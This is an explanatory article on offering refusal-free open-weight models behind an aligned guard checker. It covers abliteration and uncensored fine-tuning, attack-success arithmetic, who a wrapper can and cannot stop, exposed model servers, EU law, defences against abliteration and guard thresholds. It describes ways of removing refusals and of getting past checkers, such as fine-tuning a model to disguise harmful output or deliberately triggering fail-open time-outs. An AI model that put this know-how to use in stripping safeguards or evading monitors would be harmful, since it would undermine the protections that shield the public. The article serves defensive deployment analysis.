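# Serving open-weight models without refusals behind an aligned checker

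## What the arrangement is and why anyone uses it

An open-weight language model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and change. Most open-weight chat models come with refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Some lack it, because the developer left it out or someone later removed it. These models are unaligned in the narrow sense that they answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones.

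An operator (whoever runs a model as a service for others) can offer an unaligned model to the public by placing a second, aligned model, called the checker, between it and its users. The checker reads users' inputs, the model's outputs, or both, and blocks, rewrites or corrects whatever breaks the operator's rules. One or more checkers, with the routing around them, make up the wrapper. *GuardReasoner* (2025) distinguishes safety alignment inside a language model from filtering its input and output with a separate guard model, which is a checker trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Many commercial services use both an aligned model and a checker, but the arrangement described here relies on the checker alone.

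### How a model comes to lack refusals

A model learns to refuse from its training data. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text and little else. In supervised fine-tuning, they then show it requests paired with good responses, and for harmful requests the good response is a refusal. Usually the model then learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked, either through a separate reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly (direct preference optimisation). *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes this pipeline and adds that the resulting safety behaviour can be shallow, sometimes extending only to the first few tokens of a response.

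The simplest way to get a model that doesn't refuse is not to train it to refuse. A base model has had no such training, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions either, so it makes a poor chat product as it stands. Developers can also train a model to follow instructions without training it for safety. Young gives the example of Zephyr-7B-beta, whose developers found that removing the built-in alignment from their datasets improved the model's performance. They also warned that the model would probably produce problematic text when prompted.

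Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, can also stop a model from refusing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes doing this with either harmful material or ordinary instruction data stripped of refusals.

The third route, abliteration, needs no retraining. As a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in that space. They found that harmful requests push the state along this direction, which leads the model to decline. Abliteration edits the weights so that the state can no longer move that way. Later work suggests that refusal may involve several directions, but the idea is the same. The change is permanent, and anyone can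 pass on the altered model.

Many people share these modified models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories on the same site in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and also found a growing number of models adapted to get around their safeguards.

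### What abliteration removes and what it costs

Enthusiasts say abliteration removes a model's refusals and leaves everything else intact. On tests of general knowledge, that is roughly right. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one standard form of the edit to 24 open models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, and tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects. The largest loss was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, in DeepSeek-V3. No other model's score changed by more than 0.006. However, the edits removed only some of the refusals (on average 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the kind of harm), so these results don't show how much scores would fall if all refusals were removed.

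*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports similar results for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest change on 1,000 MMLU questions was a fall from 74.7 to 72.6 percent, in Qwen3-32B. Four of the other five models scored slightly higher after the edit.

Multi-step arithmetic is more fragile than MMLU's single-letter answers, though, because an early mistake carries through to the answer. In 2025, Young compared four abliteration tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the tool and the model, the change in scores on a set of grade-school word problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average. An operator who downloads a model therefore cannot tell how well it still performs just from knowing that it was abliterated.

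*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) found that removing refusals is not uniformly harder in newer models. Young took an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a pair of small Qwen models, and edited them all by several methods with the same search budget. He then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused, using a guard model as judge. After one method, Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65 percent of the prompts and its predecessor refused under 4 percent, but after another method they refused 11 and 13 percent. Gemma-4-31B refused 90 percent after one edit and 0.6 percent after a different one. Most of these figures come from a single run, and refusal rates shifted by a median of 9 points when Young repeated the runs on the small Qwen pair, so I would not rely on the ranking of methods.

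An operator can choose the best available copy, so the average edit matters less. Young also tested eight abliterated models published by others. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the harmful prompts, compared with 90 percent for the original, and one version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 percent, compared with 84 percent. Their average scores on five ability tests stayed within one point of the originals. Across the 42 models he edited himself for the main comparison, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. For at least some recent models, then, operators can already get copies with nearly all refusals removed and little measured loss of ability, even though some developers now train models to resist the edit.

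Ability tests can miss other changes. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models, each in its original and abliterated forms, make 21,600 weekly predictions of whether Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall. The task provoked no refusals, so any difference had to be a side effect of the edit. Given identical evidence, the abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Stated confidence fell a little in one model and rose in the other. The paper is one author's draft on two model families, but the design is careful. Fafuła also found a more mundane hazard in one of the downloaded models, which came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. The template garbled the operator's instructions until Fafuła replaced it.

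### The makers' case for uncensored models

Makers of uncensored models were early to suggest adding safety from outside the model. Eric Hartford trains the Dolphin series on data from which he has filtered out refusals. The model card (the public documentation page) for dphn's *dolphin-2.2-70b* warns that the model will comply with any request, even an unethical one, and advises readers to "implement your own alignment layer" before offering it as a service. The card does not explain what such a layer should be.

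Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, gives four reasons why such models should exist. His first is that American popular culture is not the only culture, and every group deserves a model that fits its own values. But deleting refusals gives every group the same compliant model, and somebody still has to write the alignment each group wants. Filtering the data also takes judgement. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how anyone can identify a "biased" answer without applying a bias of their own.

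Refusals also obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic roleplay, and asking out of curiosity how a bomb works. These uses are real, but a model that never refuses also serves people who would misuse it. Hartford published this objection himself in *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, for which he had GPT-4 answer his essay. Its first point was that he had overlooked the inherent risk of misuse. He found merit on both sides but judged his own argument the stronger. The risk is more than hypothetical. Michigan Public relays a Counter Extremism Project report that a man in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

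The third reason is ownership. Hartford argues that a model on his computer should answer when he asks, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants. The argument does not extend to a public service, because the person asking does not own the machine. Hartford largely concedes this, calling it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing bots to resist dangerous questions.

His last reason, composability, bears most directly on the wrapper. He holds that anyone who wants to build their own alignment must start from an unaligned model that follows instructions. This is too strong, because an operator who only wants to be stricter than the model's developer can put a checker over a refusal-trained model. But a checker that blocks can only remove answers, so if the model declines to write the murder scene, the checker can't supply one. The argument therefore works for an operator who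 wants to be more permissive than the developer on some subject.

### The operator's reasons

The operator of a refusal-trained model works under two policies, their own and the developer's. The developer's policy is in the weights, where the operator can't read it or easily change it. An unaligned model behind a checker leaves one policy in one place. Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury make a version of this argument to businesses in *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. They object that the provider of a closed service controls the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the model version and the alignment, and can see every query. Only the complaint about alignment is a reason to use an unaligned model, because any open-weight model, even one that refuses, resolves the other three.

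Abliteration.ai now sells this combination. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and a gateway where customers write their rules as code and keep audit records. However, keeping the policy in one place also creates a single point of failure, and here much of the policy is left to the customer. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company provides a moderation layer where users can set up their own guardrails, but it does not yet have robust identity verification.

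Operators also want fewer false refusals, in which the system blocks a harmless request. Removing refusals from the model helps. On 350 harmless prompts, many worded to look alarming, Young found significantly fewer refusals in 41 of his 42 edited models. But the checker also blocks some harmless requests, so the operator gains only if the checker blocks fewer of them than the refusal training did.

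Some operators need work that refusal-trained models decline. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security firm, wanted a model for authorised attacks on clients' systems. They edited the model Kimi K2 to stop refusing in one domain, which offers an alternative to removing all refusals. On their test set, its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 percent, while those for explicit content stayed at 100 percent. The edit was far from precise. Refusals for privacy violations also fell, to 44 percent, and on prompts from public benchmarks cybercrime refusals fell only from 88 to 51 percent. Still, an operator with one narrow need has less reason to remove the other refusals.

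### The wrapper, formally

Let M be the model behind, x a request and y = M(x) the model's answer. The input check I(x) equals 1 if the request may pass and 0 if not. The output check O(x, y) does the same for the answer, read together with the request. R is a standard refusal message. What the user receives is then

W(x) = y, if I(x) = 1 and O(x, y) = 1

W(x) = R, otherwise.

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail more narrowly, as a check that runs only after the model and accepts or rejects the answer without considering the request. Including the request matters because "about two hundred degrees, for an hour" may be a baking tip or part of harmful instructions. A wrapper that rewrites answers needs a third outcome, which is to return a corrected text in place of y.

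Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The input check passes it as a safety question, the model, M, lists the combinations, and the output check passes the list to the user. If either check had flagged the mention of toxic fumes, the user would have received R, a false refusal. Now suppose someone asks for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. The input check should stop this request, in which case M never runs. If the request is disguised well enough to pass the input check, an unaligned M writes the email, and only the output check can keep it from reaching the user.

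Two numbers summarise how a wrapper performs. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests for which W(x) = R. The two should be read together, because a wrapper that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

The first of them breaks into a product:

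attack success rate = a × b × c

The share of harmful requests that succeed is a × b × c, where a is the share that pass the input check, b is the share of those that draw a harmful answer from the model, and c is the share of those answers that pass the output check. If, as a made-up example, a and c are both 10 percent and the model always complies, 1 percent of harmful requests succeed. A refusal-trained model that declined nine in ten of the requests reaching it would reduce that to 0.1 percent. An operator cannot simply multiply two error rates measured separately, because c has to be measured on requests that already passed the input check, and those may well be better disguised.

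Published figures often use a looser definition. Young's 2025 comparison defined the attack success rate as 100 percent minus the refusal rate, and detected refusals by stock phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". He called the result a coarse proxy, and his later work supports this. On edited models, the phrase count and the guard model's result differed by an average of 7 points per model, and in the four main families a second classifier classified only 75 percent of the non-refused answers as harmful. An unaligned model's b can therefore be well below 100 percent even if it never refuses, because some of its answers are evasive or useless.

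## Whom the wrapper stops and whom it cannot stop

A wrapper protects the public only from misuse that goes through the service. The product a × b × c applies only to requests that pass through the wrapper. When someone reaches the model by another route, no check applies, so a and c are both 100 percent and the attack success rate is b, the model's own rate of harmful answers.

How well the wrapper stops someone therefore depends on what that person controls. Five kinds of people matter here: a user of the hosted service, a customer whom the operator allows to fine-tune the hosted model, an outsider who finds the model's network address, the operator, and anyone who downloads the weights.

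*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) addresses many of the same questions for AI services in general. It takes twenty ways of governing a model while it runs, such as output filters, rate limits and account suspension, and rates how well each holds up against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners at three levels of capability. These ratings are one expert's judgements, not measurements. A second rater checked how ready seven of the twenty mechanisms are for use and agreed exactly on five, but did not check how well they hold up against an adversary.

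### Users and fine-tuning customers

The wrapper was designed for ordinary users, who control little beyond the wording of their requests. Every request has to pass the input check, and every answer has to pass the output check. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against a state-level user. In those ratings, output filtering alone was adequate only against the low-capability user. A later section covers how skilled users get past a checker, but the operator of a hosted service can also use rate limits and account bans. A user who needs hundreds of attempts to find a request that works can run into a rate limit or lose the account first.

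Some operators also let customers fine-tune a private copy of the model. The customer uploads training examples, and the operator runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own machines. This is a serious weakness for a refusal-trained model, because the customer can train the refusals away. Ansari analyses controls by where they sit. Behaviour trained into the weights is vulnerable because the customer is changing the weights. Tool permissions and sandboxes in the serving software can survive unless the customer also controls that software. A separate moderation classifier, a rate limit on the account or the power to suspend the account can persist unless the customer controls the platform.

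An operator of an unaligned model has already put every control outside the weights, where Ansari considers controls more robust, so a customer who fine-tunes the model has no refusals to remove. But Ansari's matrix also rates output filtering as inadequate against fine-tuners of medium and high capability. This is partly because Ansari scores each mechanism as a whole, without credit for external parts that may survive, and partly because a fine-tuner can train the model not to trigger the filter. Ansari holds that external classifiers escape this second problem, but they seem vulnerable to it too. The customer cannot alter the classifier's weights, but could train the model to put harmful content in an unfamiliar form that is harder for the classifier to recognise. The operator can reduce this risk by screening the training data and by testing each tuned model, with the checker in place,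 before serving it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model unaligned by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-meaning developer who adapts an open-weight model to an ordinary task and then serves it to the public. Earlier research had found that even harmless-looking training data can weaken refusals, so the developer may unintentionally be running a nearly unaligned model with no checker in front of it.

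### The only route to the model

The outsider bypasses the checker instead of trying to fool it. In a typical deployment, the model runs in one program, which listens at a network address, and the checker runs in another, which forwards approved requests to that address. If the model's program also accepts requests from other sources, the outsider can send requests to it directly.

Leaving a model server open is a common mistake. Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on your own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers opened this way in 130 countries over 293 days. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne counted them with Censys, which scans the internet. China had a little over 30 percent of them, according to The Hacker News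 (2026).

That total overstates how many were reachable at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity. Nearly half of all hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software, so a stranger might be able to do more with them than generate text. At least 201 ran standard "uncensored" prompt templates, which instruct the model to drop its guardrails. SentinelLABS treats that figure as a minimum because the scan could detect only the prompts that servers exposed. It does not measure how many hosts ran models with edited weights.

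The researchers also didn't report how many of these servers were meant to sit behind a checker. Many probably belong to hobbyists who never planned to use one. So the study doesn't measure how often people bypass wrappers, but it shows that large numbers of model servers end up on the open internet and that anyone can find them with a scan.

The operator of an unaligned model can use ordinary network security to stop people from bypassing the wrapper. The model's server should be on a private network, accept connections only from the wrapper, and require a credential that only the wrapper holds. The same goes for any test copy, administrator's console or bulk-processing service that can reach the model. An unaligned model left open by mistake will answer anyone who finds it, whereas a refusal-trained model would still decline some harmful requests.

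### Failing closed

A checker can also fail while the network is working, because it is a program, often a large model, that sometimes crashes, runs out of memory or takes too long. The operator has to decide in advance what the wrapper does when no verdict arrives. A wrapper that fails open lets the text through, and one that fails closed blocks it. In the notation of the first section, failing closed means that O(x, y) equals 1 only when the checker has returned a pass, so a missing or unreadable verdict counts as 0.

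Suppose an output checker misses 5 percent of harmful answers and returns no verdict on 2 percent of all answers. If the wrapper fails closed, 4.9 percent of harmful answers get through (5 percent of the 98 percent that the checker judged). If it fails open, 6.9 percent get through. These figures hold only if failures occur at random. But a very long or oddly formed text is more likely to cause a time-out than a short, plain one, and a user who learns what makes the checker fail can trigger the failure deliberately. An output check that fails open would then stop none of that user's harmful answers, however accurate it is on the answers it judges.

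In the same example, failing closed falsely refuses about 2 percent of harmless users' requests for reasons unrelated to their content, and if the checker goes down altogether, so does the service. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to fail open. That can be defensible when the model behind the checker has refusal training, because the model can still refuse harmful requests that go unchecked, but an unaligned model lacks this protection. The better way to keep the service running is to have several copies of the checker and retry on another copy before refusing.

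### The operator

The wrapper does not restrain the operator, who can loosen the checker's rules, exempt a favoured customer or switch the checker off. Users have no easy way to tell. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against a deployer of even medium capability, because a deployer who hosts the model can disable the filter. Against a state-level deployer, Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate and none adequate.

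Attestation is one of the three that keep partial value there. Protected hardware produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, which an operator could in principle use to prove to outsiders that a given checker stands in front of a given model. Ansari found that the hardware exists but that none of the four large vendors surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attestation through their model APIs, so for now the public has to take the operator's word that the checker is in place.

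The operator and the model's supplier may also be different parties. At Abliteration.ai, for instance, the customer decides what the checker blocks, limited only by contract and law.

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act will prohibit certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of real people without their consent, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Under Recital 12 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it. In the second case, legality therefore depends on the provider's safety measures. A recital guides interpretation and is not itself the rule, but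 the law firm Paul, Weiss describes the prohibition in the same terms.

An operator who builds a public service around a downloaded model will usually be its provider under the Act. The recital lists refusal training among the measures a provider could use, alongside runtime guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Because these are options, a wrapper around a model without refusals does not appear to be unlawful in itself. But the provider's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. When someone reports a circumvention, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. An operator who has discarded refusal training would have to meet these requirements with the remaining measures.

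The ban is narrow. The recital refers to images, video, audio and similar material, and for intimate material only to realistic depictions, so the ban should matter far more to operators of image and video generators than to someone running a text-only chatbot. Providers can't avoid it just by moving abroad, because Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers those who place systems on the EU market wherever they are established.

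The law is more lenient with deployers, meaning those who use a system for more than private purposes. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, including by getting around a provider's safeguards. Private use falls outside the Act's definition of a deployer, which leaves it to criminal law.

### Anyone who downloads the weights

A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machine with whatever software they choose. A developer can include a checker in the download but cannot make anyone run it. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released openly in 2022, is an early example. Its standard code included a safety checker that blanked out images it classified as sexual. The checker ran on the user's own computer, in a program the user could edit, and people who didn't want the checker took it out.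 It was useful to people who wanted to avoid such images, and to developers who built services on the model and left the checker on.

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI sort safeguards into four groups. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control who has access or filter the inputs and outputs, which rules out two of the groups. The two that remain are keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model and training it to refuse in a way that survives tampering.

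To estimate what a downloader gains by removing refusals, the same team defined a "safety gap". They first estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber attacks. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. So that any refusals don't lower the score, the team ignores the model's written answer and takes whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another language model. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after someone strips the safeguards.

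Suppose a large model gets 70 percent of the questions right and a small one 40 percent, and both comply with 10 percent of dangerous requests before the edit and 90 percent after it. The large model's score rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. The small model's rises from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32. The edit raises compliance equally in both models, but it makes more knowledge available from the large one.

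In the Llama 3 family, removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in larger models, so the safety gap widened with size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the research team's summary of its own work, reports tests on models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, and stripping their safeguards did not remove that knowledge. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply after either abliteration or fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The team had tested its training code only on models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain above that size.

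The measure is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert-checked answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk. Guessing among four options yields 25 percent accuracy, so a model that complies with everything and knows nothing still scores about 0.25. The measure is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. Llama 3 is also an old family, so its absolute scores are weak evidence about current models.

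The wrapper's value also depends on the model's size. The toolkit needs a server with eight high-end accelerators to strip refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Running a compressed model takes less hardware, but the largest ones are still beyond most home computers. On the open Ollama servers, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Someone who can't run a very large unaligned model at home can still use one through a hosted service, where the checker denies them answers they couldn't get on their own computer. But a user blocked from a small model whose unaligned weights anyone can download loses only some convenience if they have a decent computer.

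| Actor | What they control | Does the checker stand in the way? | What else might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the hosted service | The wording of requests | Yes, on every request | Rate limits, account suspension |
| Fine-tuning customer | Training examples, and through them the model's behaviour | Yes, if the operator puts the tuned model behind it, though the customer can shape the text it reads | Screening of training data, tests of the tuned model, account suspension |
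| Outsider who reaches the model's address | Requests sent straight to the model | No | Private networks and credentials |
| Operator | The model, the checker and the rules | Only while the operator keeps it running | Contracts and law |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | The model and all the software around it | No | The cost of hardware, gaps in the model's knowledge, tamper-resistant training, criminal law |

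### Training models to resist abliteration

Since a checker can't stop someone who downloads the weights, some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. They try to spread out, disguise or shrink the internal signal that abliteration targets.

The simplest proposal changes the wording of refusals. Models usually decline with a short stock phrase, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one place in the model. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to give longer responses that combine a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. After abliteration, these models still refused 91 to 97 percent of 550 harmful questions, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the ordinary versions. The training lowered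 scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by about one point. Abliterating the retrained Llama 2 lowered its MMLU score by another 4.6 points and made 11 percent of its responses incoherent. The test covered only small models and one kind of abliteration.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) instead disguises the refusal signal. Its method, AMRA, edits the weights so that the layers that wrote this signal write a random substitute, then adjusts later layers to read the substitute correctly. AMRA made Llama-3-8B somewhat harder to abliterate and lowered its grade-school mathematics score by 1.4 points. Gemma-2-9B gained much more resistance, though the attack still partly succeeded, and its mathematics score fell from 56 to 34 percent. Truong also points out that a developer has to apply the edit before the first release, because an attacker can abliterate any unprotected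 copy that is already public.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, testing seven defences against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth forces the model to continue from a compliant opening. One of the defences is the team's own, also called INSEP. It trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would look for, with extra training terms to preserve the model's original refusals and ordinary answers.

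A defence can get a low harm score by damaging the model so badly that it writes gibberish, which is harmless. Their composite score therefore multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm, the lowest of three measures of response quality (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests), and the share of its original MMLU score that the model keeps.

INSEP averaged 0.799 across the eight models, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models. The next best defence averaged 0.563, and every defence other than INSEP scored below the undefended model at least once. AMRA averaged 0.378. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA kept harm very low under all five attacks, but only about half of the responses were coherent. INSEP left that model's MMLU score unchanged and raised false refusals by about one percentage point. Under the strongest attack, the model's harm score was 0.171 with INSEP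 and 0.847 with no defence.

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP and also designed the comparison it won, in which they ran rival defences at their published default settings. They later tuned several rivals on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best of these still did worse than INSEP. More importantly, most of their attacks used prompts that largely overlap those used to train INSEP, and they did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. Young found that a newer model can resist one edit and give way to another, which is a reason to expect that a different attack method could weaken INSEP. Brugere and colleagues also did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they treated as a separate threat, so their results are no evidence that INSEP protects against a downloader who is willing to retrain the model. FAR.AI needed only 51 examples to fine-tune the safeguards out of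 Llama 3.

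## Checking the request before the model sees it

In the hosted service, the wrapper can first stop a harmful request before the model runs. An input checker has only the request to work from, so it has to predict what the answer would contain. If the model never refuses, the safest prediction is that the user will get what they asked for.

### From a written policy to a verdict

The operator starts with a written policy that lists what the service will not help with, usually under headings such as violence, fraud or self-harm. The wrapper puts the policy and the user's request into one prompt and asks the checker for a label, "safe" or "unsafe". Some guard models learned a policy during training, so the wrapper can send them the request alone.

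A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The wrapper can read the probabilities of the two labels and turn them into a score:

s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

The wrapper blocks the request if s is above a threshold the operator chose, and otherwise lets it through. Suppose the checker gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. Then s is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.3. The wrapper would let this request through at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.2.

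The division ignores any probability assigned to other words, which is harmless when that probability is small. But if the checker is about to generate something other than a label, such as an essay, both labels may have probabilities near zero while s still looks like an ordinary score. A well-designed wrapper therefore also blocks the request when P(unsafe) + P(safe) is low.

### Guard models and prompted judges

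The checker can be a guard model, trained on labelled examples to classify requests, or a general aligned chat model that the operator prompts to judge them. The operator needs no training data to use a chat model and can change the rules by editing the prompt. But a chat model is usually larger and slower than a guard model, and it may answer the request or refuse it instead of labelling it. Its refusal training may also influence its verdicts, which would bring back the developer's policy that the operator wanted to remove.

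*Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, introduced the design that later open guard models followed. It is a language model fine-tuned to label both requests and answers, and it takes the risk categories from its prompt, so an operator can change them. It beat OpenAI's moderation service on its own test set of requests, 0.945 to 0.764 out of 1, because that set used the policy it had learned. On OpenAI's test set, which Llama Guard had not trained on, the two were nearly level, at 0.847 and 0.856.

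The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that use three labels: "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". To find controversial examples, the team trained some classifiers to flag more and others to flag less, then labeled an example controversial if the classifiers disagreed on it. An operator can treat controversial requests as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

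*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which Astroware AI released in July, checks only requests. Its developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million training prompts from it, following the approach of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words, such as arson with fire investigation, so that the model would not learn to treat a word like "accelerant" as proof of bad intent. An early version treated non-Latin script as a danger sign because the developers had translated only harmful prompts into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers trained the released version on both harmful and harmless prompts in all 46 of its languages.

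HaloGuard's policy is in its weights, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each category but can't rewrite the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models, of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that instead apply whatever policy the operator supplies. They fall between a guard and a prompted judge, since OpenAI trained them to classify but not for one fixed policy. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons about the text before ending its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. Because the label follows the reasoning, its probability likely reflects a decision the model has already made. The score would then be near 0 or 1, leaving the operator little to adjust except the wording of the policy and the amount of reasoning.

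Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 46.3 percent accuracy on OpenAI's internal test of several policies, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2. It adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better than these more flexible models on complex tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects with few labelled examples, where speed matters less than a good explanation. TechInformed reports that the computing power and time they need can limit their use on every request, although the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

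### What a threshold does to a million requests

In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the checker catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and refuses 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests let through | False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked |
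|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% | 250 | 0.2% | 1,998 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100 | 1% | 9,990 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 30 | 4% | 39,960 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the checker blocks 10,890 requests, of which 900 (about 8 percent) are harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a low error rate makes most refusals false. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks about 53 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks about 428.

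How far to go depends on how the operator weighs the two mistakes. If letting a harmful request through costs C_miss and a false refusal costs C_refusal, blocking is the cheaper choice on average when s × C_miss is greater than (1 − s) × C_refusal. That puts the threshold at

C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_miss)

An operator who considers one miss as bad as 99 false refusals should set the checker's refusal threshold at 0.01. A miss does more harm when the model behind the checker is unaligned, because the model won't refuse the request either. An output check reduces that harm.

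The formula assumes that s is a true probability, so that 30 percent of the requests scoring 0.3 are harmful. A guard's scores are rarely true probabilities on live traffic. About 35 percent of *HaloGuard 1.0*'s training prompts are harmful, compared with 0.1 percent of the requests in the example. Even if its scores were true probabilities on the training data, a request scoring 0.5 in the example would have about a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful. An operator therefore has to set the threshold by counting errors on real requests.

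Guard developers usually publish an F1 score instead of these two error rates. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful requests that the checker flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is often multiplied by 100. It depends heavily on how much of the test is harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the checker in the example would score 94 on a test that was half harmful but 15 on the million requests, with the same error rates on both.

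Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes show the same trade-off in a real guard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, another benchmark. The people who labelled the two sets had different ideas of what is harmful, so neither mode is better in general. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 across seven English benchmarks, but it uses the better mode for each one. An operator has to pick one mode in advance, which lowers the average to 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose).

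### Cheap checks first

The check has to run on every request, but in the example it avoids only 10,890 model runs, about 1 percent of the total. It therefore reduces total computing only if a check takes less than about 1 percent as much computing as a model run. Long requests take more computing to check, because a guard may have to process them in overlapping pieces. HaloGuard's developers estimate about four passes for a request of 10,000 tokens, and block the whole request if any piece looks unsafe. Each added piece can therefore raise the chance of a false refusal. If that chance were 1 percent per piece and the errors were independent, four pieces would give nearly 4 percent.

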